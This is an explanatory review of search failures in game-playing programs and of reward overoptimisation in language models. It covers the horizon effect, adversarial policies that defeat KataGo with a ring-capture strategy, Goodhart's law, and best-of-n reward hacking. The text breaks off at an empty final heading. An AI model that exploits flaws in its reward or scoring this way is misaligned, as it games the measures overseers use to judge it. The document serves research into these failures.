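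The program compares many lines of play and favours those with the best scores. This systematically selects lines where the loss falls just past the last position it scores, because the scores leave that loss out. The faulty plan C in the robot example won for the same reason.

Berliner also described a positive version, in which a program takes an advantage too early. In one endgame, White has a pawn close to promotion. White could guarantee a new queen by making two bishop moves first, but a search of three half-moves is too shallow to find this. The search finds that pushing the pawn now forces Black to give up a knight for it. The program takes this small gain, which makes the win much harder.

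The usual remedy, quiescence search, extends the search in unstable positions until nothing dramatic is about to happen. It prevents the crudest mistakes, such as calling a position level when one side is about to lose its queen. The program in the bishop example already had such an extension, but it considered only captures, and a quiet pawn advance trapped the bishop. Some programs also checked their preferred line two half-moves further, which would have caught this threat but not one that took two moves to carry out. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon further away could not cure the problem.

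Berliner was right that deeper search is not a cure, but he underestimated how far it could take chess programs. He believed the standard design was close to its limits. His own alternative, CAPS-II, regularly searched ten half-moves deep by considering only a few moves in each position, but it played poorly overall. Faster hardware then let ordinary programs search much deeper, and Nguyen and Ramanujan count this among the main reasons Deep Blue succeeded, beating the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If most threats in a game play out within a dozen half-moves, a program that searches that far will seldom lose to the ones that take longer.

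### Shallow traps

UCT can follow promising lines to any depth, but it can still miss a loss that is only a few moves away. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, define a level-k trap as a position, reached by one careless move, from which the opponent has a forced win that a search of k half-moves would find. They examined the positions reached after 47 half-moves in 200 grandmaster games and found that in roughly 12% of them, the player to move could fall into a trap at level 5 or shallower.

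A minimax search one half-move deeper than the trap always finds it. UCT found level-3 traps but usually missed deeper ones. A move into a trap should score close to −1, a certain loss. In one position with a level-5 trap, UCT gave the losing move −0.066, almost the same score as the move it ranked highest, at −0.056. More search did not help much. Even when UCT started inside a level-5 trap and examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed, it still scored the position above −0.15. At level 7 it found the forced win only sometimes.

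Averaging is a large part of the problem. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, one of which wins while the other 29 keep the game level. Minimax scores the position −1. UCT tries each reply once and gets an average of about −0.03, close to the score of a level position. The average falls only as the search shifts its visits to the winning reply, which may take a long time if the win depends on several exact moves. UCT also searches too deep. In a position with a level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time on positions more than seven half-moves ahead.

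Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, work out how costly a bad start can be. If a position has an average of v after m visits, the number of further visits that must all end in a win to raise it to a target t is

m × (t − v) / (1 − t)

If the average is 0 after 1,000 visits, raising it to 0.7 takes about 2,333 wins in a row. This slow recovery matters most when a program has only a few seconds to move.

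A poor evaluation cannot fully explain why UCT did badly at chess. When the team had both methods judge unfinished positions only by random playouts, UCT scored 94% against a minimax search that looked four half-moves ahead and examined about as many positions. When both used the evaluation from a real chess program, UCT with 50,000 rounds was only about as strong as minimax looking two half-moves ahead. The team thinks the difference comes from the game itself, because a chess game can end suddenly when one king is caught, while a game of Go depends on territory across the whole board and rarely collapses in a few moves. That would explain why UCT transformed computer Go but not chess. *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* (Ramanujan and Selman, 2011) found that both methods play quite well in Mancala, a game of moving seeds between pits.

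### When more search gives worse moves

Searching deeper can make a program choose worse moves, a problem researchers call lookahead pathology. In the early 1980s, Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which this happens with minimax search.

A small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose every position offers five moves, a player who is winning has exactly one move that keeps the win, and a player who is losing has none that helps. The evaluation only reports "win" or "loss", and it misjudges each position with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The program picks at random among moves that look equally good. Its chance of finding the winning move is then:

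| Half-moves searched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right move | 87% | 75% | 57% | 39% | 27% | 21% |

Pure guessing would give 20%. A lost position looks won if the search misjudges even one of the five moves available there. With an error rate of 5%, the search makes this mistake 23% of the time after one step back up the tree, and further steps compound the errors.

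Chess programs do not behave like this, and researchers have spent a long time explaining why. As Nguyen and Ramanujan recount, Nau and colleagues brought the proposed explanations together in 2010 and identified three factors:

- The branching factor is the number of moves available in each position. More moves mean more chances for a mistaken score to win the comparison.
- Local similarity is the degree to which nearby positions have similar true values. Pathology is worst when it is low, as in the calculation above, where every winning position sits next to four losing ones.
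- Granularity is the number of different scores the evaluation can give. A coarse evaluation produces many ties and cannot separate a slight advantage from a decisive one.

Real games mostly have high local similarity, meaning that neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. A chess player who is a rook ahead, for example, is usually still winning after any of several reasonable moves. Earlier studies found that this correlation is enough to remove minimax pathology, in which deeper search makes play worse. Real games also contain positions that are easy to judge long before the end. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran one program with two evaluations. Deeper search made play worse with the evaluation that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised wins at various levels. However, Nau and colleagues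 found pathology in some parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a game of the Mancala family.

Nguyen and Ramanujan invented a family of artificial games to test whether UCT can behave the same way as minimax. In these critical win-loss games, each position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others gives it up with probability γ, the critical rate. Every move from a winning position therefore keeps the win when γ = 0, and only one does when γ = 1. The same rules apply to both players.

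Their theorem covers γ = 1. It states that UCT with a budget of N positions will show lookahead pathology if its exploration constant satisfies

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

even if its evaluation of every single position is perfect. The proof has two parts. With such a large constant, the exploration term swamps the averages, so UCT always tries whichever move it has visited least and fills the tree evenly, level by level. The averages then lose the information that the program needs. With two moves per turn, the position after the right move is won and the position after the wrong move is lost. One level further down, the shares of won positions are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves at every level, and after ten levels it is about a tenth of a percentage point. Most positions in an evenly filled tree are near the bottom, so the two averages become almost equal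 and the choice becomes close to a guess.

The constant in the theorem is about 330 for a budget of 100 positions and about 233,000 for 10,000, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 for chess. Nobody would run UCT with a constant that large, so the theorem shows that the pathology is possible but gives little reason to expect it in practice.

The experiments are more informative, because they used far smaller constants. They ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 rounds of search on 500 generated games for each combination of settings. To make the evaluation errors realistic, scores were drawn from the distribution that the chess program Stockfish produces for won and lost positions. At a critical rate (γ) of 1, more search made UCT's decisions worse for every exploration constant, number of moves per turn and type of evaluation tested. At γ = 0.9, this happened mostly with many moves per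 turn and more exploration, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared. With perfect scores instead of noisy ones, more search made decisions worse only when exploration was high. Minimax also got worse with depth, especially when γ was 0.7 or above, although its evaluation could take many different values. This suggests that having many possible evaluation values protects less against the problem than Nau and colleagues thought.

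Nguyen and Ramanujan then measured critical rates in chess. They sampled about 20,000 positions at each of two stages of the game, once with random play and once with strong play. They took the sign of the score from a deep Stockfish search as the true result and counted how many alternatives to the best move would reverse that result. In 40 to 50% of the positions, the critical rate was above 0.9.

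That figure probably overstates how unforgiving chess is, because the method has no category for draws. If the best move in a level position keeps a tiny advantage and the others lead to a tiny disadvantage, the method counts all the others as throwing away a win. Critical rates in chess also vary from position to position, whereas the artificial games keep them high throughout. The paper does not show that UCT gets worse with more search in real chess, and it leaves real domains to later work. It recommends plotting a program's decisions against its search budget before relying on the program, which seems sensible because the check takes little work.

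### A blind spot that more search did not remove

Monte Carlo tree search should be reliable in Go, since the game has few shallow traps and programs play it far better than the best humans. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself and uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent played against a frozen copy and could query the copy's network but not see its internal weights. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

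The resulting adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. Against KataGo, it lets the program build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help.

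KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. The adversary won all 1,000 games against the version without search and 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level at which it is already much stronger than any human. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

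A complete search would reach the capture and score it correctly. A limited search depends on the network to choose which lines to follow and to evaluate their final positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that capture it, and most of the extra computation goes into lines that rest on the same mistake.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a May 2023 version that searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions and two more defences. The first defence trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds. The second replaced the network's design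 with a vision transformer, in case the old design was too focused on local patterns to recognise a large ring. The table gives the share of games the attacker won and the number of positions the defender searched per move.

| Defence | Attacker | Less search | More search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original adversary | 97% (4,096) | 72% (10 million) |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Retrained adversary | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) |
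| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Retrained adversary | 75% (4,096) | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 59% (4,096) | 42% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 81% (512) | 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Retrained adversary | not given | 78% (65,536) |

All the attacks in the table exploit rings of some kind. The team also found an attack that doesn't use rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

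Some of these results depended heavily on the search budget. The newly trained adversary in the fifth row looks highly effective at 512 positions and nearly harmless at 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues found that extra search raised the defender's win rate much more slowly against the strongest attackers than against an ordinary opponent. Each defence worked against the attack it had trained on, but failed against a new variant that a human player would find no harder to handle, because the variant fell outside what the network had learned.

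A network that mixes layer types does somewhat better against known attacks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the older kind of layer with transformer layers. This cut the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24% on positions from 24 of the adversary's games. However, they did not train a new adversary against their program, and the other defences had also looked good until someone did that.

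### One ideal, many approximations

Perfect minimax play is the ideal behind all of these programs, but it is less clear how much it explains about them. One participant in an online debate about theories of idealised agents used chess to defend such ideals. A complete minimax search is too slow to run, but a program can play decently by searching a limited number of moves ahead and applying a simple evaluation, which is recognisably a cut-down version of the full search. The participant added that the more general a problem is, the more its solutions tend to resemble brute-force search.

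A critic of these theories replied that the fact that a method approximates the optimum cannot explain whether it does well or badly, because the same optimum has many approximations. The critic's example was π, which can be written as many different infinite sums. Ten terms of Leibniz's series, 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − …, give 3.04. Ten terms of Nilakantha's, 3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + …, give 3.1418. Both infinite series equal π exactly, so the difference in accuracy must come from the choice of series.

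Depth-limited minimax and UCT converge to the same values given enough search, but they make different errors when the search is cut short. Minimax can choose moves that delay a loss until it lies beyond the search depth, while UCT can underestimate a loss by averaging it with better outcomes. Someone who knew only the values they converge to could not have predicted which program would do well at chess and which at Go, or that a superhuman Go program would lose to a strategy built around a ring of stones.

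The critic accepted that the point about brute-force search might be true, but answered that it is odd for these theories to tell an agent to optimise over every possible procedure, including all the ways it could do the optimising. The critic said this objection was not about which algorithms to use.

The ideal of exhaustive minimax search has been a useful guide to design, since Deep Blue was essentially a truncated minimax search with a great deal of hardware. But it is a much weaker guide to the mistakes a program will make. Predicting those requires knowing where the program stops searching, how it combines its scores and which positions its evaluation gets wrong.

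## What happens when an agent searches harder against an imperfect score?

Researchers had to train an adversary to find KataGo's mistakes, but an agent that searches for the highest score finds the mistakes in that score on its own, because options with inflated scores are more likely to rank highest. Sometimes this only makes the agent overconfident. In other cases, searching longer makes the outcome worse. The result depends on how large the errors can be and how they relate to true value.

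### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, meaning that each is right on average. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the chosen option still tends to be worth less than its estimate. If three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten such options, it averages 1.54.

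Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate does not, on average, underestimate that option. If A is the chosen option and B is the truly best one, A's estimate is at least as high as B's, but its true value is no higher. The agent therefore overestimates A by at least as much as it overestimates B. The error in B's estimate is zero on average, so the average error in A's cannot be negative.

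The curse weakens when the options differ in value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. With options worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2006) reported an average disappointment of 0.22 in this case, which they corrected to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007) after a reader found an error in their simulation.

Suppose each option has a true value V and a score U = V + e, where V and the error e are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so an option's expected true value is half its score. The highest-scoring of 10 options has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 options, these averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The larger search roughly doubles both the true value of the chosen option and the amount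 by which its score overstates that value.

An agent that knows these distributions can avoid disappointment by halving every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If some scores have larger errors than others, the agent has to shrink those scores more, and the ranking can change. For example, a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.5, so the agent should prefer the option with the lower original score.

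The online essay *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* uses the optimizer's curse to argue that most proposals for aligning AI will fail under enough optimisation. One commenter objected that the curse is not that powerful, because someone who picks the highest estimate will be disappointed but will still do better on average than someone who doesn't optimise. The commenter wasn't sure which assumptions about the errors this requires, but one concerns how often very large errors occur.

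### When a few errors are enormous

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x increases. Formally, e^(tx) × Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed. It looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but produces very large values far more often. The table gives the average true value of the option with the highest score. V is standard normal in both rows.

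| Options compared | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal error | 0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Heavy-tailed error | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed error, the true value of the highest-scoring option peaks at about 0.9 when the agent compares 20 to 30 options, then falls back towards the average of all options as the agent compares more. The highest score among a million options averages about 140, and almost all of it is error.

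Suppose an option's score is its value plus an error, and it scores 10. If value and error are both normal, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times more likely than a value of 0 with an error of 10, so high scores nearly always include some real value. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, a value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 20,000 times more likely than a value of 5 with an error of 5.

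Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They consider all options with a score of at least t and let t rise. The average true value of these options returns to the average of all options if:

- the error and the true value are independent
- the true value has a finite mean
- the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, one of them nearly always accounts for it
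- the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, so that t^p × Pr(V > t) / Pr(e > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

Conversely, they proved that if the error is independent of true value and its tail is lighter than any exponential, the average true value rises without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit.

It matters a great deal whether the error is independent of true value. In an example based on one of theirs, true value is standard normal, options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. Every error is light-tailed and averages zero, but nearly all of the very highest scores belong to mediocre options with large positive errors. The agent therefore ends up with something worth at most about 1, however long it searches.

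### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The essay on Goodhart's curse gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

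David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four forms. Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which the score contains noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes into a region where the usual relation between score and value no longer holds. For example, longer answers might be better among ordinary answers, and a reward model that learned this would still score longer answers higher when they are already far too long. In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it, and in adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the measure.

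When true value and error are both normally distributed, regressional Goodhart never makes true value fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where further optimisation doesn't help the goal, from a strong law, where it harms the goal. They prove that long-tailed errors favour the strong law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops their assumption that the error is independent of the goal. In one of its cases, the goal can't go below 0, and a heavy-tailed error that depends on the goal drives the goal's expected value to 0, which is worse than choosing at random.

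An imperfect score can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score equal to the true value plus a constant is wrong for every option but still ranks them all correctly.

### Measuring optimisation pressure

The number of options compared is not a general measure of optimisation, since a reinforcement learner never picks from a list. Researchers instead measure how far the agent has moved from its starting policy π₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the optimised policy π is

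KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all outputs y. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as π concentrates on outputs that π₀ rarely produced. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A reward model is a network that has learned from comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. To find the KL divergence, let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n × u^(n−1), and the average logarithm of this density is

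log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model answers only "heads" or "tails", with equal probability, and the reward model scores heads higher, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n tries, as with long texts.

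In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the starting policy from the reward, to keep the model close to behaviour that the reward model can score reliably. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed. For any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t³, so that one in 10^18 scores above a million. Responses above that mark average 1.5 million, so a policy that gives one once in 100,000 tries raises its average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The theorem does not assume that the error in the reward is independent of true value. If true value is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence close to zero cannot be worth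 much more than the starting policy, however high its reward.

Real reward models do not seem to be like this. Kwa and colleagues found that one 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores on ordinary generated text were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original policy. They could not search every sequence, so rarer sequences with higher rewards may exist.

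### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as optimisation increases. Asking people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

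The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the results. Setting each function's derivative to zero gives the position of its peak. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods.

| Method | Gold score | Peak | Back to the starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | d = α/(2β) | d = α/β |
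| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | d = e^(α/β − 1) | d = e^(α/β) |

The team chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, which put the peak later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

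Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL cannot be used to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

For best-of-n, the gold score has a very broad peak as the number of samples grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 after about 1,400 samples. It reaches 1.2 after about 150 samples and falls back to 1.2 only after about 22,000. Stopping at a tenth of the best number of samples would lose 4% of the gain.

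Gao and colleagues attribute the α term's shortfall to regressional Goodhart and most of the fall in true reward to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. If reward models have light-tailed errors and true reward still falls, the errors are probably not independent of true value, and whatever earns an inflated score also tends to make the response worse. They admit that the gold experiments may instead have used heavy-tailed reward models.

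This kind of failure can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference data, with GPT-4 judging quality. In both studies an AI system supplied the "true" reward, and neither measured how far that system's judgements differ from what people want.

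### Picking from many attempts

Best-of-n has since become a common way to use extra computation on problems with a right answer. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies the case where a reward model does the checking, and treats the choice as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

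Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores. Right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, a few extra samples help, and a great many drive accuracy towards zero. The top right answer and the top wrong answer draw level at roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.4, n* is about 23. If the larger standard deviation is 1.2, n* is about 270,000. In most of the reward models tested, right answers had the higher average score, and wrong answers often had the wider spread. Normal scores are light-tailed, so this is another case where the fall comes from the relation between error and value.

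A checker that returns only "pass" or "fail" sets a different limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Stroebl and colleagues that wrong programs which pass their unit tests limit the accuracy of repeated sampling. Suppose a model solves a task 10% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. A program that passes is then correct 69% of the time, no matter how many attempts came before it. If the model solves the task only 1% of the time, this falls to 17%. Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts is often small. This makes sense if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, because the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are mostly the hard ones, where a passing program is least likely to be correct.

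Checkers also reject correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard test of school mathematics that marks many correct solutions wrong because it looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. Such mistakes waste attempts but do not let wrong answers through.

The same problem appears in robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot controllers that propose N actions, from which a verifier picks one. As N grows, the verifier increasingly picks actions whose scores are too high. The paper also tests soft best-of-n, which picks at random but favours higher scores, and is related to the quantilizers in the next section. With N = 75 it helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both finishing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

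Pessimism, which means marking down options whose value is uncertain, has given better results on mathematics. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n grows, while a version with a pessimistic penalty keeps improving over the range tested. The penalty addresses the error in the score itself, whereas soft selection only makes the agent rely on that score less.

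### Can anyone predict the peak?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues argue in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that the true score under best-of-n can change direction at most once as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If so, a developer could stop increasing n at the first lasting decline. Their method, HedgeTune, calculates the best n from a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores.

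The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the half of responses with the lowest proxy scores, 1 for the next 40%, 0 for the next 9.99% and 1 for the top 0.01%. The average true reward is then 0.4 for one sample, 0.6 for the best of three by proxy score, 0.01 for the best of 100 and almost 1 for the best of 100,000, so the curve rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds when true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That seems plausible for many reward models, but it needs to be checked.

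HedgeTune also needs true rewards, which developers usually lack. Yano and colleagues avoid this by fitting two bell curves to the scores seen so far. They assume that the higher-scoring curve represents right answers, estimate n* from the fit and stop after that many samples, but never before 32. In tests with a reward model that was especially prone to the problem, this gave higher accuracy from fewer samples where extra sampling hurt, but did not improve accuracy where extra sampling helped. They acknowledge that the method may fail if wrong answers score higher on average, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

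Finding the peak from scores alone requires an assumption of this kind. If we swap the two parts of the earlier heavy-tailed example, so that true value follows Student's t distribution and the error is normal, the scores have exactly the same distribution as before. But now nearly all of a score of 140 is true value, and searching longer keeps helping. Telling the two cases apart requires information about true values.

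A third approach starts from the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider responses whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a policy that learns from M comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

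where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches roughly log(pM), the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The peak gold reward closely followed the predicted √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. More data helps only a little, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only 40%. The theory predicts how the peak should move as data grows, but it can't be used to locate the peak for a new reward model, because nobody knows p in advance.

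A developer can therefore predict the peak by extrapolating from some true judgements at small n, but only with good reason to think that the curve keeps its shape. Gao and colleagues extrapolated in this way from 1,000 samples to 60,000.

### Where a limited agent stops

An agent's search budget determines how far along the curve it gets. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example small enough to work out in full. A model gives one of three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Score and acceptability are positively correlated in the model's ordinary output, but the rare third output has the highest score and is the worst. For best-of-n, the average acceptability is:

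| Samples | 1 | 4 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceptability | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

An agent limited to four samples does best. It usually finds the good output and, because its search is incomplete, seldom finds the bad one that the score overrates.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result in a general setting. Unless designers specify the proxy reward in astronomical detail, a capable enough agent that maximises it will do worse than one that acts without any information about what people want. But for any amount of detail, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently limited agent improves on the present situation. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The law does not identify that proxy or specify how limited the agent must be.

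A search budget that is safe today may become unsafe, because faster hardware or a better search method has the same effect as drawing more samples. Tests at the smaller budget may not reveal this. If the bad output in the example had a probability of one in a million instead of 2%, an agent with 1,000 samples would find it about once in 1,000 runs, and average acceptability would appear to level off at 0.9. With a million samples, the agent would choose the bad output in 63% of runs.

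## Can a limited search be safer than a complete one?

In the invented examples so far, a limited search helped when it missed options whose scores were too high. The cleanest way to check whether this happens in a real system is to remove the search error, leave the scoring unchanged and see whether the results improve. This is usually impossible because nobody can compute the exact optimum, but two researchers did it for machine translation in 2019.

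### The most probable translation was often blank

The translation systems of that time gave every possible translation a probability and looked for the most probable one. A translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its word pieces, each given the source sentence and the pieces before it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces, there are more possible 20-piece translations than atoms in the observable universe. Systems therefore used beam search, which builds translations piece by piece and keeps only the n most probable partial ones at each step. Beam search with n = 1 is called greedy search.

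Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search the whole space of possible translations. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so the probability can only fall. Once beam search has found one complete translation, an exact search can drop every partial translation that is already less probable, along with all its continuations. The exact search follows one partial translation to its end before trying the next. Whenever it finds a more probable complete translation, it uses that translation's probability as the new cutoff. The search was too slow for everyday use, but it worked on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German test set.

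The table gives the results for one model. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measures how closely the wording matches a human translation.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Blank translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, n = 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave its highest probability to a translation with no words at all. In a made-up example, a good translation might have 20 words, each with a probability of 50%, so the whole translation has a probability of about one in a million. If the model gives a probability of one in 100,000 to stopping before the first word, the blank translation is more probable. A good translation of 40 words would have a probability of only about one in a trillion. In the experiment, the blank translation was the most probable one for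 almost all source sentences longer than 40 word pieces.

Beam search usually drops the blank translation at the first step, when it compares stopping immediately with the possible first words. At least ten of those words are usually far more probable than stopping. A good translation's probability shrinks as words are added, but by then the blank translation has already been dropped, for a reason that has little to do with quality.

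Stahlberg and Byrne then tried to repair the score. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many results were still only 30 to 50% as long. Dividing the logarithm of the probability by the translation's length fixed the length problem but not the quality. On the part of the test set where they could run this comparison, about half, exact search with this correction scored 36.4 and beam search scored 37.0. When they gave exact search the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9 and beat beam search. So complete search helped a little once outside information had removed the largest error in the score.

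Not every model of this kind ranks a blank answer highest. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied models that inflect words, such as turning the German *Bruder* into its genitive plural, *Brüder*. Across 90 languages, their Transformer never ranked the blank answer highest, and even greedy search missed the most probable answer less than 1% of the time. An older type of model ranked the blank answer highest for 81% of test words in Zarma, a language with only 56 training examples. Forster and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why translation models have this fault, though their results don't show which is right. The probability may be split among a sentence's many correct translations, or translation may need far more training data than the models had.

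Neither study tested today's large language models. Chatbots usually draw each word at random from the model's probabilities instead of searching for the most probable text, so it would matter little if that text were blank.

### Looking less far ahead

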